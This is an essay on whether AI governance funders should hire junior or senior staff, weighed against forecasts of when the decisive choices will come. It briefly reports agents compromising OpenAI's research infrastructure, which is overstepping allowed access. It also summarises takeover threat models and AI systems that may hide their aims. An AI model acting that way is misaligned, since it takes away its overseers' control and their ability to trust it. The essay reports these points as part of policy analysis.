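# When the decisive AI governance choices will be made, and what junior staff hired today will be worth then

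## The question: who will be in place when AI policy is decided

AI governance covers how governments, companies and international bodies make decisions about artificial intelligence, and the laws, institutions and agreements that help them decide well. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020), an essay arguing for the new field, defined its subject as how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, writes in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that he did not know what "AI governance" meant when he first met Dafoe about ten years earlier, and that hundreds of people now work in it. AI safety, the wider field that also includes technical work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*,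 a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

A field of that size cannot put someone in every office that may have to make a choice about advanced AI, so the people who fund and staff it argue over whom to hire. Here, a junior hire is someone with up to about three years of relevant work, whom an employer takon partly for what she will be able to do later. A senior hire has ten or more years in government, law, national security or policy and can act with authority soon after joining. Which is the better use of money depends largely on when the important decisions will come and what today's junior hires will be able to do by then.

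### What governance staff do

*How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* sorts the work into six kinds: government, research on policy and strategy, industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. Government staff brief ministers or legislators, draft bills and rules, and answer the questions their agency receives when a new AI system causes trouble. *The US AI policy landscape* names the White House, some federal agencies, Congress and the larger states as the US institutions where they may have the most effect. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that one person rarely creates a policy alone, and that working in any part of government provides a network and a knowledge of procedure that are hard to get elsewhere.

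Think-tank staff advise officials directly and write memos and papers that officials draw on. Governance staff at AI companies work on things like safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. People move between these places. Dafoe, for example, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with offices in London and Washington. By the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him about technology and human agency, he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

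### The junior pipeline

Most newcomers reach these jobs through a pipeline of introductory courses, university groups, fellowships and entry-level posts. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety, according to a guide by 80,000 Hours. The guide also cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 through fellowships for other kinds of work. Much of the pipeline's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the team. When the team surveyed 329 people in or near the field in 2023, 60% named a programme or organisation it was funding among the four biggest influences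 on their careers. That figure probably overstates the programmes' influence, since the funder ran the survey and found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about.

GovAI's Seasonal Fellowship is one of the most selective routes into AI governance. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, an advertisement for a post on the team that runs the fellowship, describes three-month cohorts of 60 to 70 people, twice a year, with an acceptance rate of about 0.5%. That amounts to 120 to 140 fellows a year and, if the rate holds for each cohort, about 12,000 to 14,000 applications per cohort. Fellows on the research track choose their own project and carry it out under expert guidance. Those on the applied track work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners, which have included the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fellowship admits experienced people moving from neighbouring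 fields as well as beginners.

GovAI has two roles above the fellowship, Research Scholar and Research Fellow. Research Scholars spend a year at GovAI, and past scholars have gone on secondment to governments and informed the safety frameworks of AI companies. Research Fellows, whom GovAI expects to be experienced researchers already, have two-year contracts and mentor newcomers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists alumni in the American, British and EU governments, at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and at think tanks such as RAND. It doesn't give the share of alumni who got such jobs or how long it took them.

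GovAI itself thinks the field lacks experienced people more than juniors. It writes in its own advertisement that "much of what the field needs most is experienced talent," and mentions research supervisors, research managers, policy advisors and heads of operations and communications. Some of these people would have to train the juniors, and there are already too few mentors. GovAI is considering a visitor programme for senior professionals, and already runs a part-time course for people with jobs in fields such as law and national security.

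GovAI's reason for these plans is that the experienced people it has in mind have the skills but often lack knowledge of AI governance and a clear way in. So a senior hire also takes time to become useful, though presumably much less than a junior one. Recruiting senior people can also be slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 established professionals who were trying to enter the wider field of AI safety. Thirteen of them, with 15 years' experience on average, called it the most complicated career change they had ever made, and one went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the same theme, so the sample may over-represent people who were frustrated.

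### Six terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its arrival can't be measured directly, and forecasters choose different markers for it, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different events. Ord would accept AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Other forecasters watch for when AI can do all of AI research and development by itself, which might happen well before most people's lives change.

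*Timelines* are forecasts of when transformative AI, or one of these related milestones, will arrive. They range from the next year or two to the 2040s or later.

The *decision window* is the period in which choices about governing advanced AI have large and lasting effects. It need not coincide with the arrival of advanced AI. *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, argues that the most important decisions will probably fall both before and after the technical milestones, and that some have probably been made already. It proposes treating their importance as spread over a range of years, whereas discussions of timelines usually treat arrival as a deadline. The window closes with *lock-in*, when nobody can in practice reverse an early choice. The window may contain many shorter "policy windows", the moments after a scandal or an election when a measure that had no chance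 a year earlier can pass.

*Takeoff* is the period between the arrival of roughly human-level AI and the arrival of AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The slower the takeoff, the more time people are likely to have to make decisions after human-level AI arrives.

*Training time* is the number of years between hiring a junior and that person being able to influence important decisions. It is easy to confuse with the time to a first useful piece of work, which is short. When a reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked whether early arrival undercuts the training of newcomers, the answer was that many people, some still at university, do useful work within a year. That may well be right, but writing a memo that a supervisor can use is not the same as having a say in what a minister does. GovAI's ladder gives a rough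 idea of the gap. Someone who went from fellowship to scholar to Research Fellow without a break would need three years and three months to reach the end of the first full contract.

*Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates leverage from probability because a planner must multiply the two to get a scenario's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, and that a person's work would do three times as much good in the early case. The weights are then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case should get about 43% of their attention, rather than the 20% its probability alone would suggest. The ratio of early to late leverage varies from person to person, and may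 be well below one for someone who cannot yet do the work.

### The dispute

The argument for funding senior people is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, while juniors need years before they can influence anything important. Money spent on juniors therefore buys influence that comes too late, and should go to people who can act now. Forethought supports part of this argument in a note on what follows if AI arrives very soon: there will be little time to train and settle in new researchers, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and researchers and policymakers who already know the field can plausibly do the most good by focusing on that scenario. Ord mostly urges people to take late arrival seriously, but his essay also includes training students in AI governance and advancing in a government career among the things that produce results only after several years.

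The case for hiring juniors is that even if AI comes soon, governments may make their most important choices while transformative AI is arriving or afterwards, when today's juniors will be experienced. The policy writer Anton Leicht stated this premise about timing most plainly in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, published in March 2025. He places the decisive period between the widespread use of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks that only then will politicians be ready to consider measures on the scale of the problem, and only then will anyone know enough to design them. The argument fails, he says, if AI moves from the first stage to the second in a rapid "intelligence explosion". Leicht does not discuss junior hiring. His premise supports hiring juniors only if they stay in the field and reach influential posts by the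 time his dangerous period begins.

Dafoe's essay gives a reason to have people in place early whichever argument is right. He predicts that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, because too much depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But experts can build competence, credibility and trusted access to powerful people beforehand, so that they are ready to make a plan when the time comes. Slow hiring is the practical obstacle to waiting. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American experts on AI security work outside government, and that federal hiring and security clearance cannot bring them in as quickly as a national security crisis would require. In such a crisis, a moderately experienced official already in government may be worth more than a distinguished outsider waiting for clearance.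 This supports hiring juniors only if they will have been in government long enough by then for someone to listen to them.

A woman who starts her first policy job at 24 in January 2027 will be 28 with four years' experience in January 2031, and 32 with eight years' experience in January 2035. If transformative AI arrives in 2028 and takeoff is so fast that the main choices are over by the end of that year, she will have worked for two years and will still be a junior. If it arrives in 2030 and the decision window closes in early 2031, she will be a capable specialist, but a head of government would be unlikely to consult her. She will be mid-career when the choices are made only if transformative AI arrives late, for example in 2035, or if the decision window is long, for example because AI arrives in 2030 but takeoff is slow and governments are still writing the important rules five years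 later. She will reach ten years, the experience expected of a senior hire, in January 2037, when she is 34.

Late decisions do not settle the matter in her favour, either. A senior hire who is 45 in 2027 will be 53 in 2035 and very likely still at work, with better contacts than hers. A long window makes the junior a serious candidate for the money. Whether she is the better one turns on four questions:

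1. Do the decisions that matter most fall before transformative AI arrives, while it is arriving, or afterwards?
2. How long do decisions of this kind take, from the first serious proposals to rules that nobody can easily undo?
3. How fast do junior staff gain influence, and how many of them stay in the field long enough to use it?
4. Will human policy staff still count once AI can do most of their work?

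## The case for experienced hires: the main choices come early

The argument for spending on experienced people has five premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. The choices that matter most fall before it arrives, or as it arrives.
3. People hired as juniors today will not be able to influence those choices in time.
4. People hired with ten or more years' experience will.
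5. Money and supervisors' time that go to one kind of hire are not available for the other.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should fill the next vacancy with a senior hire. How much of the whole budget should go to senior hires depends on how likely AI is to arrive soon, and the first premise is only that it *may*. A funder who puts that chance at one in five can accept the other four premises and still want to prepare for late arrival.

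### How soon AI may arrive

The best support for the first premise comes from what AI companies are trying to build. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for each day a person worked.

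An automated researcher is not yet transformative AI, but the worry is that it would help build a better successor, which would help build a still better one, so that AI far beyond human level might follow quickly. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

March 2028 is OpenAI's target, and its own data show some of what remains to be done. People had stepped in to steer its agents in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest, because computing power and the tasks that AI does worst will limit progress.

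*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report for the research institute RAND by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), gives a wider range. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Its authors find it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with substantial uncertainty. A junior who starts in January 2027 would have three years' experience by January 2030 and thirteen by January 2040. So the first premise is true as worded, but it covers only part of the range.

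### Which choices come early

Sucha (2025) puts dates on the second premise. In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, he argues that democracies have a window of three to five years, between 2025 and 2030, to set up effective governance of AI before AGI may emerge. AI is advancing exponentially while democratic institutions respond at their usual speed, and private technology companies already control 85 to 90% of the computing resources and talent. If governments miss the window, he thinks they risk "permanent democratic disempowerment" and irreversible safety problems. His proposals for this period include investing €5 billion of public money a year and setting up ways to coordinate internationally. If the window closes at the end of 2030, a junior who starts in January 2027 will spend most of the remaining time learning the job.

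Sucha's window is a deadline for what governments ought to do, and they may well miss it. The window also closes when it does because AGI might arrive around then, so it depends on the first premise and adds less to that premise than the precise dates suggest. If AGI came in 2038, the same reasoning would presumably give governments until some time in the 2030s.

A European think tank offers a reason why early choices could matter even if AGI comes late. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance* (2025), points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Whoever helped to draft it therefore has influence that will last for years, and people who join later will have to work within its terms. But the think tank's staff also warn that the Act may be premature and could commit the EU to a path that AI does not follow.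 And they suspect that serious international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. In that case, hiring experienced people now will not bring forward some of the largest choices. (Two of the four staff who wrote the analysis, Bengüsu Özcan and Daan Juijn, also worked on the RAND report, so the two publications are not independent of each other.)

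Companies also make important choices, and much faster. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Hardly anyone outside the company could have influenced these decisions, and a new recruit probably couldn't have either. This partly supports the second and third premises. But a two-week pause is far from lock-in, and OpenAI will face similar decisions again, when someone who joins in 2027 may have more influence.

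### The point of no return

The time left to influence AI can be shorter than the time until it arrives. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people who want to reduce the risk of AI taking control from humanity should focus on the "point of no return", when they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly. This point might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system or the world economy starts doubling every four years. For careers, he concluded that plans that take a long time to produce results are a bad idea if AI timelines are short.

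He described three ways it could happen. A developer might have a superhuman system that is still confined but that nobody knows how to make safe, while rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them to stop. Or much weaker systems might already be making so much money that political opposition to any slowdown is too strong to overcome. Or AI persuasion tools might have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. The second case is the closest to ordinary policy work. In that world, a junior hired today might reach a good ministry post on schedule, but by then the ministry could no longer do much.

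In a follow-up, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth in world GDP noticeably speeds up, though he called the arguments inconclusive. If he is right, anyone who plans around a visible economic or social marker, such as mass unemployment, has less time than the forecast for that marker implies. For example, if the marker arrives in January 2035 but the point of no return comes three years earlier, a junior who starts in January 2027 will have five years' experience at the point of no return instead of eight.

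A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that there is no single point of no return, because when it becomes too late depends on the means of intervening. The commenter gave the example of a ball in free fall that only a net can stop. The ball's momentum grows in proportion to the time it has been falling, so a net that can hold twice the momentum has twice as long to catch it. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group with some influence now that could later have drastically less. His post also allows for that influence declining over several years.

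The objection matters for hiring because people differ in how much influence they have. A former deputy minister may still be able to get a rule changed when a junior analyst no longer can, which favours the senior hire. But the analyst gains influence every year. Whether she can still make a difference by the time she has some authority depends on how fast she gains it and how fast the problem gets harder, and Kokotajlo estimated neither. His argument also allows for a point of no return after arrival, when Leicht expects politicians to consider the largest measures.

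### What experienced people can do in time

The third and fourth premises depend on how quickly each kind of hire can gain what they lack. Experienced people may be able to pick up knowledge of AI quickly, whereas juniors need much longer to develop judgement and contacts.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* provides the usual evidence for this, drawn from interviews for an earlier article. Several people who run teams at AI safety organisations suggested that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional can get a working knowledge of the AI context in weeks. Professional judgement, relationships outside the field and experience of organisations take years, sometimes decades. One organisation hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions. The new hire learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

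That is very little evidence. The writers approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply, so "several" means several out of about seven people. The interviewees were also talking mainly about operations and management jobs, which the writers themselves were trying to get into. Even about those jobs, the interviewees disagreed. One thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle to manage researchers, while another thought weeks were enough.

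*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests that mid-career professionals could learn what they need to know about AI safety, to a reasonable degree, from perhaps a week's reading and a weekend workshop. The post proposes that recruiters look for people with strong records and approach them directly, since recruiters can judge their past work. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers invited the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade, sent them some reading, gave them two days of talks and then helped the interested ones apply for jobs and programmes. Grants would pay for the career change, and organisers would match people with advisers or co-founders. The post also objects, fairly, that few established people will leave a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month fellowship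 in an unfamiliar field with no promise of work afterwards.

The post gives no figures on how many of the debaters moved into the field or how well they did. One reader doubted that such a short course would prepare people for most roles, and wondered whether brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. The same worry applies to policy. A former official with excellent contacts and three weeks' knowledge of AI could get a bad rule adopted where a junior would have failed, and the rule might be as hard to amend as the AI Act.

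The evidence on what juniors lack is somewhat better. MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the main gap for governance jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge, along with a sense of political timing and the ability to work across party lines, comes only from working in or close to government. Only a minority of the interviews concerned governance, but the gaps identified in them are ones that a former official could fill and a new graduate could not.

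Organisations may struggle to hire such people quickly. An eight-month hiring process, like the one a senior candidate described for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, would end in September 2027 if it began in January 2027, six months before OpenAI's target date. Some organisations say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire. One of them found that candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" when given real work. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. If that prejudice is common, the field is turning away people it should hire, according to this argument. The fourth premise therefore holds for some senior people, mainly those who already know the field or can start soon.

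### Whether one hire displaces the other

The fifth premise is truer of supervisors' time than of money. Mentors are already scarce, and people interviewed by MATS Research said each can take on only so many juniors before quality suffers, even where there is money for more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. An employer who hires a junior pays her salary and also gives up several hours a week of someone who could otherwise be briefing officials. At some larger organisations the limit was the number of posts, so hiring a junior there leaves one fewer post for a senior.

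But a shortage of supervisors is also a reason to hire senior staff, because one good research manager may allow a think tank to take on several juniors it would otherwise have turned away. In that case the two kinds of hire compete in the first year and support each other afterwards. This works only if the senior hires want to supervise and know enough about AI governance to do it. A retired ambassador, for example, may be worth hiring for her contacts alone, even if she never trains anybody.

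### What the argument leaves for juniors

If the main choices fall by 2028 or 2030, an employer with one post should give it to a suitable senior candidate, provided she can start soon. A junior would still be worth something. Newcomers often do useful work within a year, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and they don't need influence over decisions to do it. A senior adviser who is new to AI will need someone, who may well be 25, to explain what a safety test found and whether a company's account of it is accurate. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to have far more technical expertise throughout their institutions, which is more than a few well-connected advisers could supply.

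Late arrival is a bigger problem for the argument. If AI comes in January 2038, a junior who started in January 2027 will by then count as a senior hire, so the third premise is false and the case against hiring her fails. The sceptical reader of the forum post made a related point, that the best argument for many of its proposals is that recursive self-improvement is imminent. In that case, the reader thought, the field might accept long-term damage for short-term gains, but should do so knowingly.

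Some of that damage would take years to show. In October 2020, Kokotajlo warned people who expected AI soon about slow career plans. Someone who took a first job in AI policy that month, at 24, is now 30 and will have more than seven years' experience by March 2028. A funder who stopped paying for junior staff in 2020 because AI might be close would not have her experience to draw on now.

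## The case for junior hires: the main choices come during or after arrival

Dafoe's essay on the new field came out in September 2020, a month before Kokotajlo warned against slow career plans, and it leans toward the opposite view. Dafoe argues that at some point a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state will have to make an important choice about AI, and that earlier work is valuable if it leaves something that helps them choose well. That might be a written answer to their question or a competent adviser they already trust.

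Under his "product model", a funder pays for research to get the written answer, much as governments paid for COVID-19 research to get a vaccine. Under his "field building model", the funder also pays for the benefits to the researchers, who learn the subject, gain authority and contacts, and become able to take on newcomers. He lists "screening, training, credentialing, and placing junior researchers" among the benefits. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research, and more than half the value of technical AI safety research, comes from something other than the written product.

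Dafoe doesn't explain how he arrived at 80%, and he was the founding director of a centre that trains junior researchers. The figure also concerns research rather than hiring. Some of the benefits he lists, such as prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks, would come sooner from backing a professor than a graduate.

Dafoe's essay favours juniors mainly because he thinks any detailed plan written many years ahead will fail. If so, money spent now has to go largely into people, and people who have many years to prepare needn't be experienced at the start. But written answers become more valuable as a problem grows urgent, for example when somebody has to draft a new institution's constitution. Dafoe also thinks that the more someone expects superintelligence to emerge soon from rapid self-improvement, the more they should concentrate on the newest AI and the groups most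 likely to build it. A broad field makes more sense if AI spreads through the economy as electricity did and existing institutions have time to shape its effects. So if OpenAI gets its automated researcher in March 2028 and rapid self-improvement follows, the case for a broad field is weaker by Dafoe's own reasoning.

### Why politicians might act late

Leicht's argument for placing the largest political choices after human-level AI has five steps:

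1. Human-level AI will come before superintelligence, probably by some years, because companies need time to put it to use, build more computing capacity and find new methods.
2. Governments can shape superintelligence, because developing it takes so much computing power and electricity that it is hard to hide. They could decide who builds it, on what conditions, or whether anyone does.
3. Politicians will not seriously discuss measures on that scale until human-level AI is in wide use and has become a major political issue.
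4. Nobody will know enough to design such measures until human-level AI exists and gives a clearer view of what comes next.
5. The most important period in AI policy therefore lies between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Leicht makes an exception for a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, the first step of the argument would fail, and politicians might have no time to act on what they had learned.

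He calls the period dangerous as well as important, because human-level AI would disrupt the same governments that have to make the choices. Mass unemployment among office workers could lead to a crackdown on AI or to unsustainable welfare policies. Countries without access to the best AI might feel cornered and attack before their rivals get further ahead. Legislators would hear so many warnings at once that they might not recognise the important ones.

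The third step looks weaker now than it did in March 2025. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from a few months before the November 2026 midterms, Leicht said that AI already got far more newspaper coverage than before. He thought candidates might say fairly little about it during the campaign, but that members of the next Congress would study the results and conclude they had to act, opening a window for real policy from 2027. A junior who starts in January 2027 would spend much of that window learning how her office works. Leicht was talking largely about jobs, data centres and security, so the choices about superintelligence may still come later, though whoever makes them will have to start from the laws passed in 2027.

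Leicht has also warned against relying on a future change in the political mood. *Against Wake-Up Calls*, which he published in March 2025, the same month as the argument above, criticises people who pitch proposals that have no political support and, when challenged, reply that some AI-driven event will soon make them possible. A funder could justify junior hires in the same way, by claiming that they will become valuable after a crisis, and that claim is hard to check before the crisis.

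He also doesn't recommend training juniors. He wants to protect governments' ability to make good policy, through work on how AI affects employment, on other countries' access to it, and on keeping officials informed. He comes closest to a hiring policy when he hopes that people who already understand AI will take government jobs, but those people could be mid-career hires.

He does defend junior hiring in the interview, though for office work in general. Firms that replace juniors with AI agents for a year or two may later lack people with the five to eight years' experience needed to direct the agents. Each firm saves money by not hiring juniors and hopes another firm will train them. AI governance could have the same problem, since a think tank that trains a junior may well lose her to a ministry or an AI company. If every employer waits for another to hire juniors in 2027, few people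 will have five to eight years' experience between 2032 and 2035.

### What there would be left to decide

Leicht says little about what the late decisions would concern, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe them in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think an intelligence explosion of this kind will probably happen before 2100 and could easily be under way by 2035. It would bring what they call "grand challenges". A development counts as a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between human extinction and the best possible outcome.

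Some of this work can wait. For example, chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will add little once AI can search far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask which problems people could leave to aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that does what people intend), and they give tentative answers.

| Challenge | A choice it would raise | Can preparation wait for aligned superintelligence? |
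|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | How to control AI systems that may hide their aims | No, the risk may come first |
| Highly destructive technologies | Which defences to build against engineered pathogens and drone swarms | No, the danger may come first |
| Damage to public reasoning | How to deal with highly persuasive AI | No, the damage may come first |
| Concentration of power | Who may command automated armies and police | No, a power grab may come first, and limits get harder to agree on |
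| Competitive pressure | How to stop countries cutting corners on safety to keep up | No, the chance to act may pass |
| Lock-in of values | Whether AI may enforce a treaty or constitution for ever | No, the chance to act may pass |
| AI systems that may deserve moral concern | Whether they may own property, refuse work or vote | No, the chance to act may pass |
| Space | Who may mine asteroids or settle other star systems | No, the chance to act may pass |
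| Nanotechnology and tools for changing people's preferences | Which uses to allow | Mostly yes, though a few people should learn the subject now |

The paper also discusses how to share great new wealth and how to prepare for unforeseen developments, but it doesn't place these in either group.

The chance to influence a decision can pass long before the decision is made. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

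Many of these choices would come late, but most of the preparation has to happen earlier. That strengthens the case for experienced hires as well as juniors, because a 2027 agreement on space needs people who can negotiate it that year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give training as one reason to start early. If people remain in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may be unable to learn fast enough to keep up with the changes around them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their argument applies to whoever holds power at the time, not specifically to today's juniors. But by January 2040, a minister's adviser who was 55 in January 2027 will probably have retired, while a junior who was 24 will be 37.

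They also want at least a few people with deep knowledge of each challenge, but the supply of experienced candidates varies widely. Space law has a small group of established experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest convincing those experts of how much AI could change their subject, which is presumably quicker than training new ones. On legal rights for AI systems, they write that almost nobody has tried to work out what protections could look like, so an employer can't hire someone with ten years' experience of the question. A constitutional lawyer might still start ahead of a graduate, but by much less than in an established field.

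### Which changes come first

The usefulness of today's experience will depend partly on how much governments change before AGI arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the extent of that change depends on the order in which AI transforms different parts of life, and describes three possible paths.

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with largely the same main institutions. So someone who already knows today's procedures and officials is well placed, and a junior hire has little time to catch up.

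On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI first drives growth across many industries, while large numbers of people lose their jobs and a few become extremely rich. Governments and companies learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. By the time AGI arrives, AI is a much bigger political issue than now, and quite different groups may be in power. This is close to the world Leicht describes. A junior hire has years to learn on this path, and some of a former deputy minister's best contacts may have left office by the end.

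Forethought uses "epistemics first" to describe a path on which AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. On this path, people who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today. Forethought would then put less weight on plans that rely on present ways of making decisions. Knowledge of how a committee works in 2027 would lose value for junior and senior staff alike, but junior staff would have spent fewer years acquiring it.

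Forethought thinks the case for focusing on the silent path is weak, though it doesn't consider that focus clearly wrong. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and existing AI systems already seem close to the kind that could cause important changes. The political attention that Leicht described in 2026 came before AGI, which is some further evidence against a wholly silent path. That attention doesn't rule out a rapid explosion that begins before governments have adapted.

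The same paper contains an argument against spending now on late decisions. Only people working today can influence the earliest changes, whereas later changes can be left to later people, who will probably be more numerous and may have huge amounts of AI labour to help. A junior hired in 2027 might therefore find in 2035 that her subject is crowded and her contribution small. But by January 2035 she would have eight years' experience, compared with two for someone who entered the field in January 2033. Forethought accepts that people may sometimes need to start early on later changes, and training seems likely to be one such case, provided that human staff still matter when the time comes.

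### How early choices limit later ones

The main objection to waiting is that people who decide late can choose only among the options that earlier decisions have left open. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists developments whose effects could last extremely long, including institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power, and the settlement of space. He thinks the means for such lasting effects are fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, though he isn't very confident that the events themselves will happen. Most of these developments would need very advanced AI, so they are reasons to have capable people in place late as well as early.

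Ordinary legislation is a better example of an early choice that could leave a future official with little to do. In 2025, the US Congress considered a ban on state regulation of AI, which in one version would have lasted ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse such a ban because it passes so few laws (27 in 2023). The ten-year version would have run until about 2035, so a junior who joined a state government in January 2027 would have waited about eight years before she could help write an AI law there.

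Winter and Bullock, both at LawAI, answer the objection by recommending that governments deliberately postpone some choices and avoid heavy rules for now, because governments are bad at predicting technology. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the world's best reasoning systems. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, changing the threshold would have required a new law.

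In the meantime, Winter and Bullock want governments to build the means to regulate well later. Companies would report the results of their safety tests, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would test the most advanced models themselves, help companies protect them from theft, and let regulators update legal definitions without a new statute. This work has to start early because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. If governments begin only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

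Their plan therefore requires some important decisions soon, even if the heavy rules come late. Somebody has to persuade legislators to create these powers and fund the agencies that will use them. That is a job for people legislators already trust, so a funder who agrees with Winter and Bullock has good reason to hire some experienced staff now.

### Whether government capacity includes juniors

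Winter and Bullock consider recruiting and keeping "top-tier talent" the most important part of building government capacity. They want governments to hire more experts than current rules require, so that a large reserve is ready when something goes wrong. They don't mention juniors, and most of their proposals suit people who are already experts: higher pay, faster hiring, and a "reserve corps" of company specialists the government could call in during an emergency. If such a corps worked, it would weaken the case for hiring juniors, because an agency could bring in experienced people when it needed them.

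Their reasoning still leaves room for juniors. They argue that an agency that starts collecting information about advanced models now will know how to handle it by the time it becomes vital. But much of what an agency learns is in the heads of its staff. The work could start small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. A junior who began reading such reports in January 2027, and stayed, would have eight years' practice by January 2035. She might then be quicker to notice what a company had left out than a distinguished engineer from the reserve corps who had never seen such a report.

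Winter and Bullock also say that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on keeping their options open. They complain that even Britain spends far too little, although it gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of the American equivalent. A government that took their advice could hire both the junior and the engineer, but a charitable funder with money for one post still has to choose between them.

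At some point, the people in reserve also have to be put to use. According to *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, capacity building is good in a wide range of possible futures, but it can't go on forever, and people will eventually have to gamble what they have built on particular projects. The case for junior hires doesn't include a date for this. A funder who always expects the main choices to be ten years away could pay for cohort after cohort of junior staff and never fund work to get a law passed.

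## The case for a mix: planning for early and late arrival together

Nobody knows whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or 2048. A field that hires only experienced people because it expects AI in 2028 will have few successors for them if AI arrives in 2048, but if it hires only juniors, nobody on its staff will have much authority in 2028. Some planners therefore want to spread effort over the whole range of plausible dates. Toby Ord has worked on this problem since 2014, when the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

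### What to build first

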